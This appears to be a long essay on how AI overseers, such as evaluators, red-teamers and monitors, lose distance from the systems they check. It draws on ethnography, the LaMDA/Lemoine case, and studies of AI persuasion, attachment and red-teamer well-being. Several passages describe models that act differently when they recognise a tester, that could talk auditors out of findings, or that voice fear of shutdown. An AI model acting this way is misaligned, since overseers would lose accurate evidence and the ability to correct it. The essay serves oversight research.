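The classic defence of taking sides is Howard Becker's 1967 essay *Whose Side Are We On?* Becker argued that social researchers can't avoid having sympathies, so they should ask themselves where those sympathies lie. In a prison or a school, people tend to assume that whoever is in charge knows best what goes on there, which Becker called the hierarchy of credibility. A researcher who takes prisoners' accounts seriously therefore attracts charges of bias, while one who relies on the warden usually escapes them. Becker still wanted researchers to use methods that could prove their favourite beliefs wrong, and he condemned as sentimental any refusal to investigate something for fear of what might turn up.

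For the same reason, an evaluator may seem neutral when repeating management's explanation of an incident but partisan when siding with a worried junior engineer. But Becker's argument does little to defend Willis, who listened mainly to the lads even though the boys they mocked were also near the bottom of the school's hierarchy.

Some feminist researchers deny that criticism requires detachment. They argue that many people can think critically about things they are involved in. Women who study women's lives, for example, belong to the group they study, and they can still criticise those lives and try to change them. This is a good answer to the claim that involvement always destroys judgement, but involvement could still make some criticisms less likely, which would be enough to cause problems in oversight.

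In *Political Activist As Participant Observer* (1979), the sociologist Barrie Thorne describes joining Boston's movement against the Vietnam draft out of conviction and deciding about a month later to study it for her dissertation. She came to oppose some of the movement's main tactics, such as mass returns of draft cards, and eventually doubted the value of the draft counselling she did herself. A committed member could evidently criticise the movement, but her views closely followed those of the Boston Draft Resistance Group, the organisation she had grown closest to. The group had argued against the card returns all along, and many of its activists came to share her doubts about counselling.

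Closeness can also produce knowledge that a distant observer would never get. Adler and Adler say that they got closer to high-level drug dealers than earlier researchers had, and that the dealers would not have trusted them if they had refused to join in the drug-taking. They remark that nobody praises an ethnography because its authors kept their distance. In their view, distance can distort judgement too. They decided against studying a nearby evangelical university because they doubted that, as New York Jews, they could form the connection needed for unbiased work. Au, in a short LSE post, adds that researchers who are too afraid of going native remain observers and miss what social relations mean to the people in them.

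This argument has some force in AI oversight. METR's evaluator at Anthropic found flaws in the company's monitoring partly by talking to the people who had built it. But that requires only candid conversations and access to the systems. The Adlers went much further. They looked after dealers' children, testified for dealers in court and took one dealer in when he left prison.

### The case for distance

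In a 2019 article on sceptical ethnography, Gary Alan Fine defended what he called relational distance, arguing that some detachment leaves researchers freer to doubt what people tell them. Rao's interviews suggest another advantage, which is that people tell strangers some things they don't tell friends. If she is right, an overseer who gains an engineer's trust may learn more about some subjects but less about others.

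Researchers who defend closeness provide some of the best evidence for keeping distance. Peter Adler told his basketball players unwelcome truths about their slim chances of turning professional, and years later several who had never graduated thanked him. But Adler and Adler also thought hard about what not to publish about the players and the drug dealers, and they suspect that they held back. They cite a maxim among sociologists that people write only about the second-worst thing that happens to them. That kind of omission is tolerable in an ethnography but not in a safety report, because the worst thing is what the report's readers most need to know.

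A newer argument is that researchers should learn from the distance participants keep instead of treating it as a barrier. Zhang and Zhan (2025) make this argument in *Taking distinction practices seriously*, having noticed that the drug users and rural-to-urban Chinese migrants in their fieldwork often set the distance themselves. It counts against the idea that more closeness always means better research, though it doesn't defend detachment as such. An embedded evaluator might learn something from noticing which engineers avoid them and which topics make a friendly team go quiet.

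The two camps are closer than they sound. Adler and Adler end by urging researchers both to get close and to keep an analytical distance. The camps disagree mainly about whether one person can do both for years, and how much it matters if they fail. Ethnographers mostly want to understand how life looks to the people they study, and sympathy helps with that. An overseer needs that understanding too, but must then reach a verdict that may hurt the people who helped the overseer understand. The case for distance is therefore stronger for overseers than for ethnographers.

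### Diaries, breaks and outside readers

Field notes are the ethnographer's main defence against losing distance. Annette Lareau fell behind with hers while studying two elementary schools. O'Reilly quotes her explaining that she enjoyed feeling accepted in the classroom, and that thinking about notes reminded her that she was a stranger. Lareau concluded that researchers should not go into the field unless they have time to write up their notes afterwards. Thorne forced herself to type hers every night, even during the movement's most frantic weeks. An overseer's records might give a similar early warning, so someone should ask why if an evaluator who used to document every conversation starts relying on memory.

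O'Reilly also keeps a diary of her feelings, separate from her field notes, and thinks it may help her keep a stranger's perspective. She advises recording first impressions in detail, while everything still looks strange. In their first week, overseers could write down what surprises or worries them about a system, and then reread the notes after six months. If something that once alarmed them now seems normal, they can ask whether they have learned a good reason to worry less or have just got used to it.

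*A Confessional Representation of Ethnographic Fieldwork in an Academy Sport Setting* (Bowles, Fleming and Parker, 2021) traces ethnographers' confessional writing back to Bronisław Malinowski's private field diary, published after his death. Researchers now publish such accounts of themselves, partly to convince readers that they are sincere and were really there. These confessions can make readers trust a researcher more without making the research any less biased. Disclosing friendships in an evaluator's report could have the same effect.

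Time away from the field also helps, if only because participation is tiring. The anthropologist Thomas Gregor and his wife at first tried to live as villagers in an Indian community in Brazil. He came back from treks through the forest too exhausted to learn much, so they gave up and turned to systematic research. Leaving for good can be hard, and O'Reilly says that many ethnographers endlessly put off writing up, the step that separates them from the field. Adler and Adler managed to leave by starting each new study during the last few years of the old one, when they had collected most of their data and were mainly writing.

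The case for planned breaks rests on experience like this, not on any trial. Rao's second interview also suggests that a break may not undo closeness, because six months away did not make her a stranger again. Regular time away might be most useful to overseers for writing and reflection. It seems less likely to restore a newcomer's ease in asking awkward questions.

Outsiders can notice what a researcher has missed. Peter Adler sometimes lost his analytical perspective while travelling with the basketball team, so his wife, Patricia, debriefed him into a tape recorder after important events and reminded him to write his notes. She was only partly an outsider, since she had befriended the players' girlfriends and the couple fed the team most Sundays. When the couple presented their research on children's friendships at a conference, another speaker said that she would hate to be their child,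 and the Adlers began to wonder whether they had abused their power as parents. An overseer's drafts likewise need at least one reader who has no friends at the developer.

Researchers can also spread their attention across rival groups. Walker's 1988 study of pupil cultures, like Cusick's, began with one clique, in this case male footballers. But Walker also spent time with three others, "the handballers", "the Greeks" and "the three friends", so that he could see relations between the groups from each side. An embedded evaluator could likewise talk to the product teams and the company's internal critics as well as the safety staff who host them.

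This is hard to keep up where groups demand loyalty. Thorne tried to belong to both of Boston's draft resistance organisations, partly to get a rounded view for her study. Members of both distrusted her and pressed her to choose, and within about eight months she had shifted her main allegiance to one group. Evaluators who work with competing AI developers would face similar suspicion, and trade secrets would add to it.

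## How people come to side with an AI system they work with

Undercover officers and ethnographers get close to people who grow tired, take offence and go home. A conversational AI model is available at any hour and usually replies warmly, no matter how often someone has insulted it or tried to trick it that day. It can produce arguments in its own favour, for instance that it has feelings or that a tester has misjudged it. It may also infer who is typing and adjust its responses. People under observation also argue for themselves and adjust to their audience, but a single model can do so with every overseer at once.

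Overseers encounter these features to different degrees. Red-teamers and model-welfare staff talk to models for a living. Monitors mostly read logs, so a model has few chances to charm or persuade them. Embedded evaluators probably spend more time with engineers than with models, though they may use the developer's model as an assistant while they evaluate it.

### A bias tester at Google

Blake Lemoine is the best-known overseer to have taken an AI system's side. In 2021 Google was checking whether LaMDA, a conversational language model, was safe enough to use in public products. The safety team had a long list of concerns but nobody to look into bias, so it borrowed Lemoine, an engineer with expertise in bias. In 2023 he told the technology news site Futurism that the evaluation had been part of his job for one quarter. He led LaMDA through conversations and other activities and reported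 anything objectionable to the developers so they could retrain the model. He had not been on the team that built LaMDA, but he had been a beta tester for the same lab since 2016.

Lemoine checked LaMDA for prejudice against particular religions, among other things. According to NPR's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), Lemoine, who calls himself a Christian mystic priest, then continued the conversations for his "own personal edification", and one day he got a reply saying that LaMDA had a soul. Other replies described loneliness, a fear of being turned off and a wish to study with the Dalai Lama. Lemoine asked himself who he was to tell God where souls could be put. He said that when he pressed Google's executives on the question, a vice-president laughed at him.

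Lemoine also said that LaMDA asked for a lawyer, that he invited one to his house to talk to it, and that LaMDA "chose to retain his services" (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). He said Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began making filings, but Google denied this. According to Lemoine, the lawyer backed off after major law firms threatened him.

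In June 2022 Lemoine published a transcript of his conversations with LaMDA, and The Washington Post profiled him. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, which cut off his access to the model. On his blog, he told LaMDA that he missed it and hoped they would talk again soon. Google dismissed him soon afterwards. In 2023 he still believed that some AI systems have feelings.

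This case shows that an overseer can become an advocate for the system without years of daily contact. The change happened largely in conversations outside Lemoine's assignment. The cause is much less clear. His religious views may have made it easier for him to accept that a machine could have a soul. LaMDA's replies may have persuaded him, or he may have grown attached to it, as his blog post suggests.

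He later told Futurism that he was leaning towards shelving human-like AI for about 30 years, which someone loyal to LaMDA would hardly want. He had also reported a hazard in LaMDA itself. Its developers had trained it to help users with their needs, and he found that this led it to psychoanalyse them, which he considered dangerous for people in distress. His sympathy for LaMDA evidently didn't stop him from criticising it, but nobody seems to have published a check of his bias reports, so we can't tell whether it softened those.

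Most experts who commented thought Blake Lemoine was wrong to believe that LaMDA was sentient. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared Lemoine's impression to seeing a face in the moon. But a tester who had discovered real feelings in a machine would have behaved in much the same way. Whether models have interests at all is a question for model-welfare research.

Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive. This suggests that few people openly sided with an AI system as Lemoine did in 2022, although Google had an interest in saying so and anyone who privately agreed with him had good reason to keep quiet. An overseer who grew fond of a system and stopped writing up some of its failures would not have made the news. Models have also become far more capable since 2022.

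### How Anthropic's staff treat Claude

Gideon Lewis-Kraus spent months reporting inside Anthropic for an article that The New Yorker published in February 2026. He discussed it in a radio interview, Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026). The host, Tonya Mosley, said that, according to part of the article, nobody at the company likes lying to Claude, its AI model. Lewis-Kraus gave a practical reason for this. Future versions of Claude learn from text that includes accounts of how people treated earlier ones, so constant lying might teach them that people can't be trusted. Staff still have to deceive Claude, because they need to see what it does when a situation appears real. Testers who disliked doing this might design fewer or gentler deceptive tests, though nothing in the interview suggests that anyone has.

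Staff were less kind to the version of Claude that ran a small shop in the company cafeteria. They tried to order fentanyl and medieval weapons from it, invented discount codes, and talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below the market price.

The researchers who study Claude's internal workings come across as curious and fairly cautious. Josh Batson secretly instructed the model to keep steering a conversation about quantum mechanics to bananas and to hide the instruction. When Batson asked about the bananas, Claude denied mentioning them and described itself as coughing nervously. Batson said it might be lying but that there were other interpretations. An internal tool he used to look further showed associations with anxiety, but also with playful performance, as if the model had treated the exchange as a game. His colleague Jack Lindsey saw nothing mystical in Claude, but found its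 apparent ability to notice changes in its own internal state "pretty spooky".

Many employees also depend on Claude. One engineer said that in six months he had gone from writing all of his code himself to writing none of it. An overseer who relies on a model this heavily would lose a useful assistant if an unfavourable finding led the company to withdraw it. Accountants would call this a self-interest threat, and it could sway even an overseer who felt no warmth towards the model.

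None of this is evidence of bias. Lewis-Kraus worked with public-relations minders close by, and most of the people he described build or study Claude and aren't responsible for checking it. The remark about lying is the host's paraphrase, not a quotation from an employee. The interview is most useful for showing that respect, mockery and suspicion towards a model can coexist in one office, so a manager who listened only for affectionate language would get a poor idea of who had lost their judgement.

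### When the model recognises the tester

An AI system may also behave differently with its overseers than with other users. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User awareness in frontier models*, tested whether models change their behaviour when they recognise the user. They ran Claude inside Claude Code, a programming tool that puts a logged-in user's email address into the text the model reads. They gave the model 280 user identities, 70 from each of four groups: prominent people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans.

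Claude did the same four tasks under each identity, with about 100 items per task. It chose an action in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really act that way. It also estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions, graded another answer out of 10, and responded to borderline harmful requests. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 for everything else.

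Claude was slightly humbler and stricter with prominent AI figures than with ordinary users. On average, its confidence in its own conduct fell by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving the hard questions fell by 1.5 points, and the grades it gave fell by 0.11 out of 10. Some individuals produced much larger shifts. With Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests with suspicion. It treated the linguist Emily Bender with 14 points more suspicion than an ordinary user. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effect. The researchers found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment, and they think the differences arose by accident in training.

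The effect also occurs in models other than Claude. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, Askell's name lowered confidence in 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. But the names with the largest effect differ between models. On GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's name produced the largest shift, and Askell's ranked 45th.

A well-known overseer may therefore form an honest opinion of a system from behavior that isn't typical of it. Suppose a famous safety researcher finds a model modest about its abilities and unusually willing to give people the benefit of the doubt. The researcher may come to like it and report that it is humble and helpful. They have weighed the evidence fairly, but the model behaves a little differently with them. The same-evidence test would not catch this error, because the researcher would reach the same verdict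 on any system that behaved that way. Replacing them with another famous researcher might not help either, because the model may behave differently with that person too.

Overseers who aren't famous can also be affected. When the researchers gave invented employees of AI labs a job description that involved testing models for misaligned behaviour, Claude's confidence fell by 3.8 points, more than it did for the average well-known figure in the field. The same may happen with a red-teamer whose account or saved notes mention the job. Reading the model's written reasoning would rarely reveal this, because in the main experiment that reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials.

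The obvious remedy is for overseers to repeat important tests from ordinary accounts that contain no trace of who they are. This takes little effort, and overseers could also use the results to see how much their identity matters. Some tasks probably need this more than others. In a pilot, Zhong and colleagues found no effect on more clear-cut questions, such as whether a transcript showed a model gaming its score. They also measured answers to fixed prompts, and nobody yet knows whether the shifts grow over a long working relationship. A monitor who reads logs of other people's sessions avoids the problem almost entirely.

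### Open argument and gradual influence

AI models can change people's minds in a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The humans included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. These debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

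AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were bad at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Overseers have an advantage over these participants because they can stop, check the claims one at a time and come back the next day.

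Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system with bad aims could persuade the people who audit it. Their follow-up survey is mildly reassuring, because among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect, though most overseers talk with the AI system repeatedly.

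Persuasion in paid studies may also be a poor guide to persuasion in ordinary use. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in ordinary use. A week later, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) published a field experiment that helps explain why, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

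The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though a more sensitive scale showed a very small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was growing, which at first sight is good news for anyone worried about slow drift. Another point every eight weeks would add up to a shift of six or seven points in a year. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the subject heard more than twice as many covert arguments as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded.

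However, the covert arguments were rare, and four in ten people in the group never encountered one, because they seldom discussed anything that led to basic income. Overseers such as red-teamers and welfare researchers, by contrast, talk to the model about its conduct or nature all day. An earlier part of the same experiment is closer to their situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, and secretly instructed some of the chatbots to present social media favourably. These chatbots shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the open conversation about basic income, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

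The rarity of covert arguments also explains only part of the difference. Even among people who heard one, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained case. Participants rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it, and a trained overseer should be at least as alert to bias. On this evidence, a long interview in which a model argues that it suffers, or that its suspicious behaviour was harmless, is more worrying than months of small hints.

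These experiments are also limited as evidence about overseers. The chatbots argued because researchers had told them to, whereas a model under evaluation normally has no instruction to defend itself. The participants were changing their minds about public policy, in which most of them had no professional stake. No experiment seems to have tested whether a model can talk professional overseers out of a finding.

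*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days but did not raise it, even when the AI argued for what they already believed. If that holds for oversight, a model would be more likely to make a monitor doubt a justified alert than to turn the monitor into a devoted supporter, and the doubt could look like ordinary caution.

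In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Participants who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the AI as more collaborative, and trusted AI more, than those who heard the case against. An overseer's feeling that a model has been a good partner is therefore poor evidence that it has told them the truth. Later corrections reversed the misleading effect, so after a long conversation in which a model defends itself, it would make sense for a colleague who took no part to argue the other side before anyone closes the case.

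### Attachment after weeks of use

People can also grow attached to a chatbot that isn't arguing for anything, as happened in the four-week experiment with relationship-seeking AI. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more among active users than in the comparison group, and perception of the AI as empathetic rose by 26 points more.

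Some participants whose attachment had increased still denied having formed an emotional attachment, with 21 of them citing reasons such as the AI's text-only interface or limited emotional intelligence. They may have been right, since someone can value a tool more without having feelings for it. But overseers could also sincerely describe themselves as unattached and still have changed, so asking them directly about attachment will probably miss some cases.

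Trust may be linked to these feelings. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who trusted a chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it by the end of the study. The researchers did not control how much anyone trusted the chatbot, so they treat this as a hypothesis for later work. Trust could encourage dependence, or the reverse. The reverse would matter more for oversight, because deciding how far to trust a system is a large part of an overseer's job.

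A model's memory of its overseer could strengthen the relationship between them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people sought advice from language models every day for five days. Some of the models drew on earlier conversations or on a survey about the user, and people who used these personalised models came to differ from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. We can't infer much about a career in oversight from five days. But an overseer has little need for a model that remembers them, and switching memory off would also remove one of the clues a model can use to recognise its tester.

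Most of these participants used chatbots for company, advice or everyday tasks. Overseers look for faults and see far more of a model's worst output, which may make them less likely to side with it. But a red-teamer who spends all day abusing a model that keeps replying politely might end up feeling guilty towards it. We can't tell from studies of ordinary users which reaction is more common.

At the end of its month-long study, *Neural steering vectors* asked people how much they expected to miss the AI, from 0 to 100. It also asked whether they thought the AI was conscious, and answers to that question correlated only modestly (0.28 to 0.30) with its other items. A survey of overseers should therefore probably ask about beliefs and feelings separately. Lemoine had both, but someone else might miss a model while being sure that it feels nothing.

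Behaviour could be more revealing than a questionnaire. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers checked whether people had carried on without being asked. An AI company could likewise measure how much more time its overseers spend talking to the model they check than the job requires. This measure would be crude, because many staff use the same model to fix their code or plan a holiday, but it would have picked up Lemoine's conversations about religion.

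## Red-teamers: playing a harmful role and leaving it afterwards

Unlike Blake Lemoine, who spoke to LaMDA as himself, red-teamers spend much of their time playing somebody else, often somebody they would despise. They succeed when the model helps that character cause harm. Besides coming to side with the model, they might therefore keep some of the character's traits after they stop playing the role.

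Unlike content moderators, who read other people's posts for a social media company, red-teamers have to produce the harmful material themselves. Gillespie and colleagues quote one red-teamer's motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) interviewed a tester who read white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers talk, then brought the language back for the team to work through together.

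Red-teamers help write the vile content they see, so they can't blame it entirely on someone else, as a moderator can. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this".

### Why producing harm might be worse than reading it

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this cycle of playing an attacker and recording the results "interactional labor". They begin with content moderators, who tend to be more distressed the more often they see disturbing material. Red-teamers see such material too, so they probably face some of the same risk.

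Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part in harm worsens its psychological effects. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence they had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety. One explanation is moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs.

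Pendse and colleagues argue that playing a harmful role can be stressful for red-teamers even if they don't hurt anyone. They cite a 2006 experiment in which Mel Slater and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's study of obedience in virtual reality. Participants gave a computer-generated woman a memory test and, on instruction, punished her mistakes with electric shocks of increasing voltage. They knew she wasn't real, but their bodies and behaviour still showed stress. People who communicated with her only by text were stressed too, though less than those who could see and hear her.

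The experiment is good evidence that pretending to hurt someone can be unpleasant. It doesn't show that the unpleasantness lasts, because the researchers measured reactions during the experiment. The comparison is also loose, since the virtual woman was a victim, while the model in red-teaming is more often an accomplice. Most red-teaming is also closer to the text version of the experiment, which had the weaker effect.

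Pendse and colleagues discuss several kinds of harm together, but these need different remedies. A tester may become distressed, take on the malicious character's outlook, or start to sympathise with the model under attack. Distress mainly affects the tester's health, while the other two could change what the tester reports.

### Distress

There is more evidence for distress than for the other outcomes. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI, interviewed 22 and held workshops with 14. They found that the better people were at attacking a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. But only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming, and most of those also moderated or labelled content, so it is hard to know which part of the job caused the distress.

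Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare in the survey, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point scale. Workshop participants later voted on 11 challenges the researchers had identified. Moral injury was among the three they agreed with least, though only one participant was an AI tester. Pendse and colleagues cite this study and press reports as evidence of nightmares and PTSD symptoms among red-teamers, which makes the problem sound better established than it is.

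*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured testers' feelings before and after they attacked chatbots. The 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who face a common prejudice that they are less able. They spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express this prejudice. Their distress and negative mood rose sharply, and five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said the session was too short. One participant was hurt by the replies but proud of having obtained them.

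The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of writing attacks from that of reading insults about oneself. It also had no follow-up, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted.

However, in one of the few studies to compare attacking with reading, participants reported effects on their well-being more often after reading. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, paid participants either tried to make the chatbot break its rules or read finished conversations and judged them. They then said whether the task had affected their well-being more than similar work without harmful language. They said yes in 12 of 533 surveys about attacking (2.3%) and 13 of 209 about reading (6.2%).

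The two tasks also differed in how much control people had over the material, which may matter as much as who wrote it. Attackers could turn down a topic in advance, whereas readers saw a conversation before they could decide to skip it. In addition, many attackers in the pilot thought they had seen nothing harmful. Reading alone can be unpleasant. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 62% of the people who labelled toxic text said at least once that it affected them more than similar work without such text.

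Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) may also be evidence against the idea that attacking is usually distressing. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly, and Pendse and colleagues say these red-teamers felt positively about the work. However, the well-being survey seems to have covered people who reviewed transcripts, so it may not show how the attackers felt.

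Testers who don't ask for help may still need it. Gillespie and colleagues raise this objection to organisers of a 2023 red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference, who pointed out that nobody had used the on-call therapists.

### Taking on the character's outlook

Some actors have trouble leaving a part behind. Pendse and colleagues cite performers who played patients with depression or advancing cancer for medical trainees and began to notice similar symptoms in daily life. Other actors mistook a character's thoughts for their own or had nightmares about the character's traumas. These cases show that role absorption can happen outside police work, but not how often it does.

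Red-teaming can also involve less acting than the comparison suggests. In Kim and colleagues' study, the most common attack was to tell the model to play a bigot, such as a sneering job interviewer, which made the tester more like a director than an actor. Other participants wrote as if they held prejudiced views themselves, and one felt guilty about inventing experiences to make an attack work.

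Content moderators can change their views without playing a role. Pendse and colleagues cite a law review article and a 2019 investigation by the technology news site The Verge, which describe moderators adopting fringe views from the posts they reviewed. If repeatedly reading such posts is enough to change someone's views, de-roling won't solve the whole problem, because the moderators had no role to leave. Such views might also spread among colleagues. It is unclear from either account how many moderators were affected.

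Kim and colleagues found signs that testers could absorb a model's claims in under an hour. Some participants began to wonder whether the insults were true, or whether other people privately agreed with them. One said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". On the questionnaires, participants came away believing that others thought less of their group, and feeling less worthy as members of it. Their private regard for the group, the measure closest to sharing the bigot's opinion, did not fall significantly, but with only 20 participants the study could easily have missed a modest change.

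One of Sparrow's red-teamers felt bad about some of what they had written but asked the researchers to note that they didn't believe it. A general question about "impact" would not have distinguished this discomfort from taking on the character's views.

Playing a harmful character may be more likely to change what a red-teamer finds shocking than to convert them to the character's opinions. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud a person's judgement. No study seems to have followed red-teamers for months to see whether their severity ratings change.

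### Sympathy for the model

There is very little evidence that attacking a model makes people fond of it. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants were relieved when an attack failed, and a few found the model's refusals moving. One agreed with the model more when it refused than when it complied. But most were surprised at how easily it produced abuse, and several said they would trust AI less in future. A short spell of red-teaming apparently made them warier, but the effect might be different for someone who has attacked the same model for two years and watched it improve.

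Testers may also go easy on a model for reasons other than affection. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later. Another said that when his team exposed a flaw in the system's basic design, managers were furious and ordered the team to stop.

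A third interviewee thought that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults in the same way the developers do, which makes their attacks predictable. As with over-rapport, certain attacks never get tried, but here the cause is a shared way of thinking. Counselling would not help with this, though more distance from the developers might.

### Getting out of character

Actors use de-roling to remind themselves who they are outside the role. Pendse and colleagues describe an exercise in which an actor thinks of the character as a friend and works out which traits belong to the friend and which are their own. Few red-teamers will want to think of a trafficker as a friend, so Pendse and colleagues suggest that they imagine the malicious user as a separate person who works alongside them. A tester could finish by naming something the character wanted that the tester does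 not.

This resembles what Curran's undercover officer did with "Lucy". But the identities Girodo's agents had assumed later came back, which suggests that a vivid persona might also be harder to drop. So a tester probably needs a clear boundary more than a detailed backstory.

Actors often de-role in a separate room and use physical movement to mark the change. Pendse and colleagues suggest that people who work on a computer could use a separate user profile, alias and chat application for attacks. Logging out then marks the end of the role. A separate account also makes it harder for the model to recognise the tester, as long as nothing in it mentions the tester's job.

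Some journalists who handle traumatic images use small rituals before and after a session, such as imagining a raincoat or a sheet of bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. Prepared prompts can also give testers some distance by making the words feel less like their own. But a tester who only runs other people's attacks will find fewer new ones.

These practices come mainly from theatre and journalism, and nobody seems to have tested whether they work for red-teamers. Most are cheap and unlikely to do harm, so a company could reasonably try them while it collects evidence.

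Some other ways of making testers feel better could weaken the test. Kim and colleagues recommend counting a model's safe replies as achievements, because testers who get credit only for drawing out abuse have to celebrate being insulted. But testers who also get credit for safe replies have less reason to keep trying to draw out harmful ones. A company could instead thank testers for being thorough, whatever the result.

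Pendse and colleagues also want companies to tell red-teamers which safety features their work led to, and to present the job as part of a mission to protect people. This may well ease guilt, but it could also encourage testers to identify with the company, particularly if the company takes credit for the mission. Telling testers about users who avoided harm would be safer than telling them how responsible the developer is.

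### Limits on exposure and a change of work

Pendse and colleagues borrow a comparison from trauma journalism, which likens distressing material to radiation because people need to track their dose. Journalists learn to notice their own early signs of strain in their behaviour, emotions, body, and beliefs about the point of the work. One person may start missing deadlines, while another sleeps badly. Testers could write down their usual signs before they begin, since strain may later make the signs harder to notice.

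The red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey typically handled harmful content for 15 hours a week, in stretches of 1.5 hours. Most of the full sample did so for 30 to 40 hours a week. More continuous exposure was associated with poorer sleep, which gives some support for short sessions, though the survey can't establish causation. Moderators also make material easier to bear by shrinking images and turning off sound. Red-teamers can do the same unless the harm is in the visual detail or sound they would remove.

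Limits for one person can increase the load on another. According to a tester in *Organization Matters*, managers moved men who disliked testing for pornography to other work, and women gradually took over the task because managers thought they were less likely to quit. A company should therefore count hours for the whole team, including contractors. One interviewee told Zhang and colleagues that well-being sessions were not available to vendors' staff.

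Automating red-teaming reduces the need to play a harmful role more than the need to read harmful content. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports simulations that needed no human participants, but the researchers still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. They warn that people who review automated attacks face exposure similar to that of people who attack by hand. Reviewers don't have to think up the attacks, though, so automation may reduce guilt more than numbness.

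Research on social workers suggests that a mixed caseload protects against compassion fatigue, a loss of sympathy caused by one's work, so varied assignments may help red-teamers too. They would also break up long periods of playing one character. But varying the topics would not reduce loyalty to a model if every topic involved the same model, so testers also need some time with other developers' systems.

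Changing subjects does limit how much expertise a tester builds. Kim and colleagues' participants struggled until their first success and then improved quickly, so a tester who changes subject every few days may never get past the initial struggle. An assignment of a few weeks seems a reasonable compromise. Whether companies should also set fixed terms, like those of auditors, is a separate question.

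### What a debriefing can and can't do

In theatre, debriefing means talking with others about what it was like to play a part. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers meet regularly to discuss their successful attacks and how it felt to carry them out. Hearing that others felt guilty could reassure a tester that their own guilt isn't a sign of hidden cruelty. Testers from different companies might be able to meet too, since confidentiality agreements usually cover a model's weaknesses but may not cover testers' feelings.

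In a survey that Pendse and colleagues cite, content moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not significantly less distressed than the rest. The services may still have helped, because people in worse shape may be more likely to use them. Moderators also worried that counsellors would report to their employer, so a counsellor for red-teamers should be independent of the company.

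Clinical trials give reasons to be careful about the emotional side of debriefing. For years, many people received a single session of psychological debriefing soon after a traumatic event. A facilitator took them through what had happened, what they had thought and how they had felt, in the hope of preventing PTSD. In a 2002 Cochrane review of the trials, Suzanna Rose and colleagues found that single sessions with individuals neither prevented PTSD nor reduced distress.

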